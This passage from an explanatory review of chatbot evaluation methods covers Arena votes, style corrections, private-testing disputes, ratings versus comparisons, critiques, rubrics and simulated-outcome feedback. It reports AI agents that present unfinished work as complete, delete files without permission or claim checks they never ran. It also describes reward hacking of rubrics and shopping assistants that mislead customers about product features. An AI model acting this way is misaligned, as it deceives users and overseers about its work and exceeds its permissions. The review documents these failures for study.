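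These votes have an advantage over most annotation because the voter wrote the request, so she knows what she meant by it and what she wanted the answer for. New requests arrive every day, which makes the test harder to memorise than a fixed list of questions, and voters don't know which company's model they are judging. Users also seem to respond to more than presentation. Using an economic model of demand for chatbots, Caoui estimates that improvements in intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain, and 71% for coding.

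Arena's votes are probably among the best data available on which model people will enjoy using for everyday requests. They are less informative about whether the answers were true or the advice worked. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* shows that around 70% of votes are the first in their session, which suggests that many people judge after fairly brief use.

### Length, formatting and the style correction

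In 2024, the operators asked how much of a model's score came from the look of its answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γz))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, z measures the difference in style between their answers, and γ measures how much that difference sways voters. For length, z starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal (0.02), while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different (0.33). The operators then rescaled this number to compare length with headings, bold text and lists.

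Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual in such rescaling, an answer one unit longer beats an equally strong rival 56% of the time, equivalent to about 43 points on Arena's scale. Lists seemed to matter more (0.111) when the operators left length out, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

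The correction lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. As of October 2026, *Chatbot Arena* on the tracking site LLM Reference lists the corrected text ranking as the default view.

LMSYS acknowledges that this analysis is observational, since nobody randomly lengthened some answers and left others alone. A model that works through a problem step by step writes longer answers and is also more often right, so the correction may remove credit the model deserves. The correction also can't remove the effect of features it doesn't measure. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended it to emoji and positive tone, with the same caveat about hidden causes. The correction applies only to the leaderboard, not to models that developers train on the raw votes.

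An experiment with deliberately flawed answers gives firmer evidence that presentation can outweigh truth. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare such answers, and found that answers with factual errors did better than ones that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Because the researchers added the flaws themselves, the result doesn't depend on guessing why people voted as they did.

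### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Developers also had reason to optimise their models for Arena. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, Maverick immediately took second place on the leaderboard. Users who tried the published model were puzzled because it didn't seem that good to them. The leaderboard had ranked a different version. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the customised version's contests for public inspection, added the published version to the leaderboard and tightened its rules.

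Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a similar account in an interview quoted by Willison (2025). He said that the published model had no such tuning and so ranked "further down". In one example from the data-labelling company Surge AI, a user asked the tuned version what time it was, and it replied with bullet points, bold text and emoji but never answered the question.

The two Maverick models are the closest example here to a controlled comparison, because they shared a name and a developer, and one had been tuned to win votes. They may also have differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the gap in rank to style alone.

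Surge AI also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells expert labelling, so it has an interest in finding public votes unreliable. The figure is weaker evidence against the votes than it seems, because two experts judging the same pair in the MultiPref dataset disagreed about as often.

### The dispute over private testing

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused Arena of favouring large companies, based on an analysis of two million contests involving 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

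Their main complaint was that some companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. In the weeks before Llama 4 came out, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, or 43 including its image-reading models. To test what this could achieve, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

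The operators answered in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The main points of disagreement were:

| Issue | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from private tests | About 50 or 100 points in simulations | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, then fading to zero |
| Same model entered twice | 17 points apart | Within the margin of error |
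| Who may test privately | A few preferred companies | Anyone, capacity permitting, under rules public since March 2024 |
| Training on Arena data | Raised a win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% | The test used an AI judge and no human votes |

The simulated gains deserve little weight because they depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions differed. The paper reports gains of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

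The operators' reply about the duplicate model doesn't address selective publication, though. The overlapping margins mean that luck can explain the 17-point difference between the copies, and a company that publishes only its best score benefits from that kind of luck. Each copy's score had a margin of about 21 points either way, or a standard error of about 11. If 27 identical models had errors of that size, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average. Willison complained that LMArena's first public response also failed to address this kind of cherry-picking.

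As LMArena says, such luck fades as new votes come in after the release. It promised to label a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. Real differences between versions persist, and LMArena considers this good because companies can then use the leaderboard to find their best model. That holds only to the extent that votes reflect quality. If voters favour long answers, a company that picks the most popular of 27 versions will tend to pick a wordy one.

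The two sides also argued about data. Companies receive the requests sent to their models, and Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI got 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%, but the two sides differ mostly in how they define "open". The paper counts 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with only their weights published, for a total of 38.6%.

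Access to the data can help because requests recur. Of the requests that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. In the training experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a small model on mixes containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. With more Arena data, its win rate on a set of 500 Arena questions more than doubled, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. As LMArena points out, an AI judge scored the answers to those 500 questions, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain on the live leaderboard. But it suggests that a model can get better at Arena's questions without getting better in general.

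These problems concern which models voters saw and which results became public, so better judges would not have fixed them. They do not show that individual voters judged badly.

### Arena in late 2026

Arena has since become a large business. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its paid evaluations bring in $100 million a year. According to Arena (2026), it raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion. The company now has a financial interest in the goodwill of the AI developers whose models it ranks, and most of what outsiders know about its methods comes from the company itself.

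Arena still relies on the public rather than on experts. Its Arena Expert ranking (Arena, 2026) is limited to expert-level questions but not to expert voters. The operators also continue to find biases in the votes. In 2026, they began turning one in ten ordinary chats into a contest partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias, as it had done for length.

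In July 2026, Arena added a fact check because voters rarely have time to look up every claim. Software extracts the claims that a web search could settle, search agents estimate the probability that each is true, and the answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. An answer that makes no such claims ties with one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false. The default ranking leaves out these results, but visitors can choose a ranking that weights them at 25% and the votes at 75%.

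Arena checked over two million claims this way. In the text contests, answers contained about five claims each, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors occurred independently, half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.87⁵ = 0.50), though errors probably cluster in fewer answers. Popularity and accuracy were only weakly related, and most of the top models lost points as the weight on facts increased. The checkers are AI systems and will make mistakes, but these results are direct evidence that votes on real requests leave out much of what matters about accuracy.

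Arena now gives new models a provisional score before people have voted on them, using a reward model trained on millions of past votes. The reward model's rankings correlate with the later human rankings at above 0.98, so it predicts popularity well. It will also reproduce any preference voters have for longer answers or confident errors.

For AI agents, Arena gave up pairwise votes. Its agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, randomly assigns a model to each session and measures what happens during it. Three of the five original signals came from the user: whether they marked the task a success, whether they praised or complained, and whether they accepted the agent's corrections. The other two were how many turns the agent took to recover from a failed command and how often it tried to use tools that didn't exist.

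These signals also had to be fixed. The correction signal at first rewarded agents for fixing a mistake after a complaint, so an agent that made no mistakes got no credit. Arena redefined it in September. In November, it reorganised the leaderboard into six indexes drawn from 10.9 million sessions and retired the signal for nonexistent tools, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026).

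Users can be satisfied with an agent's work and still be wrong about what it did. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present it as complete, which it calls "bluffing". In October 2026, Arena launched a separate Alignment Index based on 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had not.

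## Trials of ratings, critiques and checklists

Arena stopped using pairwise votes to evaluate AI agents but kept them for chatbots. A developer who distrusts such votes can instead ask people to score each answer, judge it using a list of its flaws, or check it against written criteria. Researchers have tried all three methods but have seldom had the same people judge the same outputs in two formats.

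### Scores and choices for the same answers

A person who gives one answer a 5 and another a 4 ought to prefer the first when she sees them together. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this with answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose the better of two answers or called them equal. Across 500 pairs, the ratings and the choices conflicted 59.4% of the time. (The text of the paper gives 58%, but according to its table that figure belongs to GPT-3.5, which judged answers in the same two formats.)

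Most of these conflicts were mild. In 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which happens easily when most answers score between 5 and 7. The two formats produced different winners in only 14.2% of the pairs.

People also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, gave half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and the choices agree 63.1% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45%). The two calculations aren't exactly alike, but changing the format seems to have mattered about as much as changing the annotator.

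The annotators' explanations don't show a consistent effect of format either. In one example, people comparing two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating the denser answer marked it down for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper also mentions a case where raters rewarded density and people comparing answers rewarded accuracy.

The researchers then trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, using GPT-3.5's judgements because they had too few human ones. For each of 553 new requests, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked one. When people compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings and to 45.1% with the one trained on choices. When people rated the answers instead, the gain was 5 points with the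 model trained on ratings and 4.3 points with the one trained on choices.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each feedback format favours models trained on it. Choice-trained models have a fairly large advantage in head-to-head comparisons. But when responses are rated individually, rating-trained models lead by only 0.7 points, and a win rate measured on 553 requests has a margin of error of about 4 points.

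Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, ran a cleaner test by having the same experts judge the same works in both formats. They used 150 Chinese paintings of three types, with five experts for each type. The experts scored each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and also compared paintings in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the experts rank the paintings identically and 0 when their rankings show no overall agreement. Agreement averaged 0.795 for pairs and 0.697 for scores, and it was higher for pairs in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

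For each quality, an expert made 612 comparisons but gave 50 scores, so mistakes were much more likely to average out in the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage of comparisons remained after they equalised the number of judgements. It tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception, where two experts are less likely to mean the same thing by a 4. The trial could not show which ranking was correct, since paintings have no ground truth.

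The scores were still useful, because comparisons alone can't distinguish the best of 50 masterpieces from the best of 50 poor paintings. The researchers used paintings whose scores the experts agreed on as fixed points for the scale. This reduced the average difference between two methods of converting choices into scores from 0.28 to 0.16 points on the five-point scale.

Scores therefore fix a fault in the comparison format, because they can record how good each output is and how much better one is than another. The proofs described earlier show that a developer with enough accurate cardinal data can identify the best model. Scores don't help with the other two faults, the limits of the judge and judging too early.

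### When comparing is more accurate than scoring

Scores seem bound to contain at least as much information as choices, because anyone can turn a list of scores into a ranking. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this in seven experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each experiment had 100 participants, whom the researchers assigned at random to give numbers for single items or to compare items in pairs. They then converted the numbers into an order and counted how often each group got the order wrong. Five of the tasks had a known right answer:

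| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of misspelled words | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparing was more accurate than scoring on every task. It was also faster, partly because two items need two scores but only one choice. People evidently don't compare by scoring each item in their heads and subtracting. Someone may have no idea how many miles separate Denver and Chicago but still know that Boston and New York are closer together. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that scores would have to contain more information than choices only if both had the same kind of random error.

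A single choice still carries less detail than a number, so fewer errors don't settle which format is better for estimating quality. Shah and colleagues worked out the trade-off for random errors. If people give n scores, spread evenly over d items, and each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, then the average squared error of the estimates is

error per item = dσ² / n

With 10 items, 200 scores and a σ of 2 points, this is 10 × 4 / 200 = 0.2. The error from comparisons shrinks in the same way as n grows, but with a different σ and an extra factor that doesn't depend on n. The same format is therefore better for both small and large samples, and which one it is depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is. The theorem doesn't give the crossover point, because its upper and lower limits for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. The researchers recommend trying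 both formats on a few items whose answers are known.

They pooled the answers of five people at a time. For distances between cities, comparisons had about half the squared error of scores (0.168 versus 0.330). For misspelled words, scores had very slightly less error than comparisons (0.350 versus 0.358), but the difference was much smaller than the variation between samples of people.

The spelling task is the closest of these to checking a chatbot's answer, since people have to find flaws in a text. Both groups had error rates on it not far below the 50% expected from guessing. If people don't notice the flaws, changing the format helps only a little. The theorem covers only random errors, not errors that all the judges share.

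### When the judge is a language model

Developers often replace human judges with language models, and evidence about one kind of judge may not apply to the other. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) had five language models judge answers both in pairs and one at a time. The first test used 319 pairs in which one answer looked good but did not follow the instructions. Every model did better when it scored the answers separately. GPT-3.5 was right 52% of the time with separate scores and 36% with pairs, and GPT-4o was right 88% and 86% of the time.

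With ordinary answers, four of the five models matched human preferences more often when they compared two answers than when they scored each one separately. GPT-4o matched them 69% of the time with pairs and 52% with separate scores. Ties may account for some of that gap, because a model that gives both answers a 7 has not chosen between them.

The researchers also read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the model had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer and then chosen it anyway. Making the model assess each answer separately before comparing them raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the deceptive pairs from 36% to 54%, but barely changed GPT-4o's.

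These models are old, and the gap was already small for the strongest of them. Newer models still make related mistakes. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared two research proposals that differed by a single planted flaw. They missed many of the flaws, and their verdicts depended on which proposal came first. They also favored specific detail and conventional methods, even when the flaw was in those features.

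Jeong and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people making complex choices relied on superficial features, but they tested no people themselves. In Hsee's experiments, seeing two options together helped people use information that they could not interpret when they saw one option alone. The behaviour of GPT-3.5 does not show that human annotators should stop comparing.

### Showing the judge a list of flaws

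A critique changes the judge's task from finding flaws to checking whether the listed flaws are real, which is usually easier. In one example from OpenAI, a program is supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir". It checks only whether the file's location starts with those characters, so it would also open files from "/safedir2". A reviewer could easily miss this error, but once a critique points it out, she can confirm it in a minute.

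Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether critiques written by a language model help people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. They first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with, so annotators judged one summary at a time and listed every flaw they could find. Half of the annotators also saw eight of the model's critiques. Some summaries were written by people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect. Annotators found this flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them.

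The writers of these misleading summaries also judged whether each complaint was valid. They accepted 73% of the complaints made without help and 71% of those made with it. But annotators with help complained more often, so the number of invalid complaints rose from about 0.2 to about 0.4 per summary.

Annotators who saw AI-written critiques gave the model's ordinary summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 without critiques. The lower rating may be more accurate, though a list of eight critiques could make almost any text look worse. The task was fairly easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) estimates that a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, yet annotators with critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

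Critiques can also leave out problems that the model can detect. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at classifying an answer as flawed than at writing a critique that explained the flaw to a person. They saw no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied computer code rather than summaries. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out such bugs. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than other contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

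CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than people working without it. Contractors who edited its critiques fell in between. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), other contractors preferred the critiques of assisted reviewers to those of unassisted ones more than 60% of the time. OpenAI admits that people sometimes gave a wrong label after reading about an imaginary bug.

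False reports matter most when real bugs are rare, because most reports can then be false, as with the detector for dangerous messages. A critic that was stricter about what it reported would waste less of the reviewer's time but miss more bugs. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this tradeoff by making critiques longer or shorter, but they did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

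They also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second annotator read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second annotators gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of critiques, because the 24% excludes answers in which the critic found no problem.

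Neither experiment trained a chatbot on the better judgements to see whether it improved. OpenAI later wrote on its alignment blog that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. OpenAI's newer code reviewer can search the whole project and run the code.

### Help that people trust too much

More recent trials have tested how people use such help when it may be wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to check the accuracy of single sentences from Google's Gemini. On 1,918 sentences, individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7%.

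The AI did much worse on the 280 sentences it was least confident about, getting 60.5% right, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of the human raters. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters could also see the web evidence the AI had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies that they judged about 85% of the difficult sentences correctly.

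The AI's help was less useful when raters saw its explanation, verdict and confidence as well as the evidence, because they then relied on the AI too much. As raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that steered them towards a verdict began to do harm. A developer who tests an aid on new annotators may therefore overestimate its value for experienced ones.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used hard questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. They told their 192 participants that the model was usually but not always correct. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it, and the other half went straight to the conversation. Reading both sides helped people when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. When a model is right 75% of the time, a loss of 4 points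 on the questions it gets right cancels a gain of 12 points on those it gets wrong.

In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people using a language model had done better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse than those who didn't. The researchers suggest that many participants used their own answer when they had one and otherwise trusted the model. That strategy works less well as models improve and people have less knowledge to add.

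A person's attitude to AI can also affect their accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked and corrected AI-suggested labels for tables of emissions data. Those with a more negative view of AI changed more of the correct labels, but were more accurate overall because they left fewer of the AI's mistakes in place.

A shared critique can also create agreement without making anyone more accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial with a submission to a machine-learning conference. The original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four other people used the same AI critique and scored it 5, 5, 5 and 6. Four raters are too few to prove much, but scores this close are what we would expect if the critique anchored them.

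Results have been more encouraging when the task was only to find more problems. In a controlled study, people using a visual tool called *ExCritique* (2026) identified more faulty AI explanations in a short session than people using a simpler tool. However, finding more problems is a narrower task than correctly judging which explanations are sound.

When people use critiques to decide what to review, they can overlook errors the critiques missed. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset about AI agents, annotators checked errors that language models had reported. To save effort, they reviewed only records in which a model had reported at least one error. Their checks show how often the reported errors were real, but no one reviewed the records in which the models reported none.

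Critiques mainly address the limits of the judge, but they can also make up for a limit of pairwise comparison by recording the reason for a judgement as well as the choice. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) trains a model with critiques in which annotators tell it how to correct a video caption, so each critique has to cover every error and explain how to fix it. But a critic that reads a business plan can only point to a doubtful assumption, and can't tell the annotator that the business failed.

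### Scoring an answer against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge uses to score one output. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), former management consultants assessed reports by three AI agents on 70 business tasks. The source documents contained deliberate traps, such as inconsistent units or a footnote that contradicted the main text.

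An expert gave each report 0 to 3 points on data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution and format. Each report also went through about 15 pass-or-fail checks written for that task. The combined score, out of 100, is

score = 0.5 × V + 0.5 × (r / 3) × 100

where V is the percentage of checks passed and r is the average of the five expert scores. If any criterion gets a zero, the whole score becomes zero. To count as acceptable, a report needs no zeros, an r of at least 2.5 and a V of at least 80%.

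Suppose that a report gets 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 from the expert and passes 80% of its checks. Its r is 2.6, its score is 40 + 43.3 = 83.3, and it is acceptable. A second report also passes 80% of its checks and gets 3 on four criteria, but it gets 0 for data integrity because it contains invented figures. Its r is 2.4, so the formula alone would give it 80 points, but the rule about zeros reduces its score to 0. This severity is defensible because, in one of the tasks, a single wrong revenue figure would have undermined a decision to invest about €4.5 billion.

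The choice of rule affects which agent looks best:

| Agent | Average score | Reports with a zero | Acceptable reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 deep research | 61.4 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research | 52.6 | 30.0% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.5 | 41.4% | 12.9% |

By average score, o3 was far ahead of Claude. By acceptable reports, it had 11 out of 70 and the others had nine each, which is no meaningful difference. (Newer models have since replaced all three.)

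A pairwise comparison would have hidden how poor most of the reports were. If one agent's success on a task were independent of the other's, about 73% of the pairs from o3 and Claude would contain two unacceptable reports, and an annotator would still have to name a winner or call a tie. The rubric avoids this problem because every report could fail.

It also helps the judge know what to look for, as the checklist did for the students who checked whether agents had completed computer tasks. It can't supply knowledge she lacks, so an expert who believes an invented figure may still award full marks for data integrity. In Asthana and colleagues' trial, a second expert reviewed the first one's scores but did not score the reports independently, so we can't tell how closely independent experts would have agreed.

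HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics to grade medical advice. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries wrote the criteria. The best models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third below their average. They were particularly weak in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

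A win rate could hide that weakness, since a dangerous answer counts as only one lost comparison. Scoring each conversation separately lets a developer look at the worst ones, if the test includes them. Like the consulting rubric, though, HealthBench scores advice before anyone has acted on it, so even a criterion that requires the chatbot to recommend an ambulance doesn't measure whether the patient recovered.

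### Training a model on its rubric scores

Experts can't write a new rubric for every question in a large training run. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write the rubrics instead, in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They collected more than 5,000 questions with two reports each, and had at least three experts choose the better report in every pair. They rewarded the model when the report that most of the experts preferred scored higher on its rubric. Another language model did the scoring, and the researchers then trained a research agent on the resulting scores.

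The score of a report is a weighted average:

S = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each v is the report's mark on one criterion, from 0 to 1, and each w is that criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric gives coverage a weight of 3, depth 2 and readability 1. Report A gets marks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, so it scores 5.2 / 6 = 0.87. Report B gets 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, so it scores 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

If report A had invented most of its sources, it would still win because nothing in the rubric covers this, and training would make such reports more common. If the rubric also included accuracy, with a weight of 4, and A scored 0.1 on it and B scored 0.9, the overall scores would be 0.56 for A and 0.81 for B.

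Lv and colleagues warn that incomplete rubrics lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. Adding a criterion doesn't always prevent this. If the rubric asks for "claims supported by sources", a model can earn marks by attaching a plausible source to every sentence, unless the judge opens the sources. The more a developer trains against a fixed rubric, the more important it is that each criterion is hard to game.

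Their data has a weakness of this kind. Before the experts saw any reports, reviewers removed those with evident factual errors or disordered citations and kept the two best for each question. This made the comparisons more informative about fine differences in quality, but the experts rarely had to choose between an accurate report and an obviously inaccurate one. Their choices therefore gave the rubric writer little reason to include accuracy. A second reward, for rubrics that another language model considered logical and complete, may have partly compensated for this.

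The learned rubrics matched the experts' choices better than generic rubrics did, and agents trained on the learned rubrics improved on a public benchmark for research reports. That benchmark uses language models to judge comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well a report follows instructions, none of which directly measures whether the report is true.

Learning rubrics from pairwise choices turns a single verdict into detailed feedback, but the rubrics also reproduce the experts' oversights. If experts consistently prefer reports with impressive but invented statistics, a rubric that rewards impressive statistics will match their choices very well.

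### Ties and "cannot judge"

A judge may click "tie" because she sees no difference between two answers or because she doesn't understand either of them. The tie is useful information about the answers only in the first case, since in the second it reflects only her own lack of understanding.

Developers often discard ties. Bansal and colleagues removed them before training their reward model on choices, although GPT-3.5 had called 47% of the pairs equal. Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 30 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 call it a tie. Without the ties, A wins 75% of the time and leads by 1.1 points under the Bradley-Terry formula. If each tie counts as half a win for each answer, A wins 60% of the time and leads by only 0.4 points.

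One alternative is to treat a tie as an outcome in its own right. In one of their two methods, Zhao and colleagues used Davidson's extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which does this for the painting comparisons:

P(tie) = νe^((a+b)/2) / (e^a + e^b + νe^((a+b)/2))

The scores of the two items are a and b, and ν describes how readily judges call a tie. With ν at 1, two equal items tie a third of the time, while items two points apart tie about 24% of the time. A tie therefore counts as evidence that the scores are close. The formula doesn't account for how carefully judges looked, so a good answer and a bad one will seem equal if judges share a blind spot. This could have happened when the developers called most pairs of secure and vulnerable programs equally secure.

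A separate "cannot judge" label would help only if raters were willing to use it. Jain and colleagues offered raters the option "Can't confidently assess" but asked them to avoid it, and counted it as wrong when calculating accuracy. A rater loses nothing by guessing if abstaining earns no credit. With 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.7 for abstaining, she would do better to abstain whenever she was less than 70% sure.

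McAleese and colleagues let their contractors decline programs, but the contractors declined only 4%, usually because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken. The researchers found that contractors sometimes lacked the knowledge a task required, for example about a particular Python library, but the contractors apparently didn't treat this as a reason to decline.

When people couldn't compare a pair, Christiano and colleagues left it out of the data. This excludes guesses but also removes the cases that people find hardest. If annotators abstain mostly on long technical answers, the reward model will learn mainly from short, simple ones but will still score the long ones. Jain's team handled uncertainty more usefully, passing the 280 sentences that their AI was unsure about to another judge. A developer could likewise send the pairs that annotators abstain on to a specialist, or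 give the annotators more time.

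## Feedback from outcomes instead of impressions

Annotators who compare, score or criticise an answer usually do so before anyone has acted on it. Outcome-based feedback comes from what an answer led to instead of from how it looked. There are three main sources of it, and each changes the role of the comparison:

| Source | Example | What happens to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | A program passes its tests, or software accepts a proof | The check replaces it |
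| Measured result | The landlord mends the boiler | The result replaces it, or the person sees the result before choosing |
| Simulated result | A shopper learns whether the television she "bought" has the feature she needed | The person still chooses, but knows more |

### A simulated purchase

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues tested feedback based on simulated outcomes, using a shopping assistant built on small open models. For each conversation, they picked one of ten kinds of product and created three items, each with a price and eight features. A feature could be present, absent or unspecified. The assistant could see the full list, but the customer had to ask.

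A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the assistants in two shops, decided what to buy, and said which shop's service it found more satisfactory. With immediate feedback, it compared the shops without learning how the purchase had turned out. With partial hindsight, it first learned whether the item it had bought met its requirement. The researchers used 10,000 such comparisons to train each assistant. Both methods used pairwise comparisons and differed only in what the customer knew and when it judged the service.

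To find out whether the customer had really been helped, the researchers defined the true utility, U, of each decision:

- U = 0 if the customer buys nothing.
- U = −1 if the item doesn't meet the requirement.
- U = (price of the cheapest suitable item) / (price paid) if it does.

In one test, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution and wanted the cheapest one. Television A cost $1,860 and had 8K resolution, B cost $1,010 and had no stated resolution, and C cost $1,438 and had 8K resolution. The possible decisions score as follows, if an unstated resolution counts as failing the requirement:

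| Decision | True utility |
|---|---|
| Buy A | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| Buy B | −1 |
| Buy C | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |
| Buy nothing | 0 |

The assistant trained on immediate feedback said that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended C. Until the television arrives, the customer has good reason to prefer the first assistant, which seems to have saved her $428.

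As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell. For the assistants based on Llama-2-7B, the final averages were:

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Separate reward model | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimization | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
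| Direct preference optimization | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Hindsight made the average positive, though still low.

Liang and colleagues explain that a judge who predicts the result relies partly on what the assistant said, so the assistant can raise its score by encouraging false hopes. A simulation that ignores the conversation prevents this. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When the researchers used the assistant's own small model to simulate results, true utility was still 0.12.

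The simulation does have to look far enough ahead. Suppose that each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, and that the best and worst possible rewards at any step differ by R. If the simulation stops after N steps, the part it leaves out can change the difference in value between two assistants by at most

Rγ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. A harm that appears only after the simulation stops does not affect the judge's choice.

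Partial hindsight also leaves some facts hidden. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the assistant trained with hindsight named only a $950 model, although a suitable one cost $770. The purchase scores 770/950 = 0.81, but the customer would be satisfied because she never learns about the cheaper model. Waiting longer doesn't solve this problem, which is again one of partial observability.

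### The same assistants with human customers

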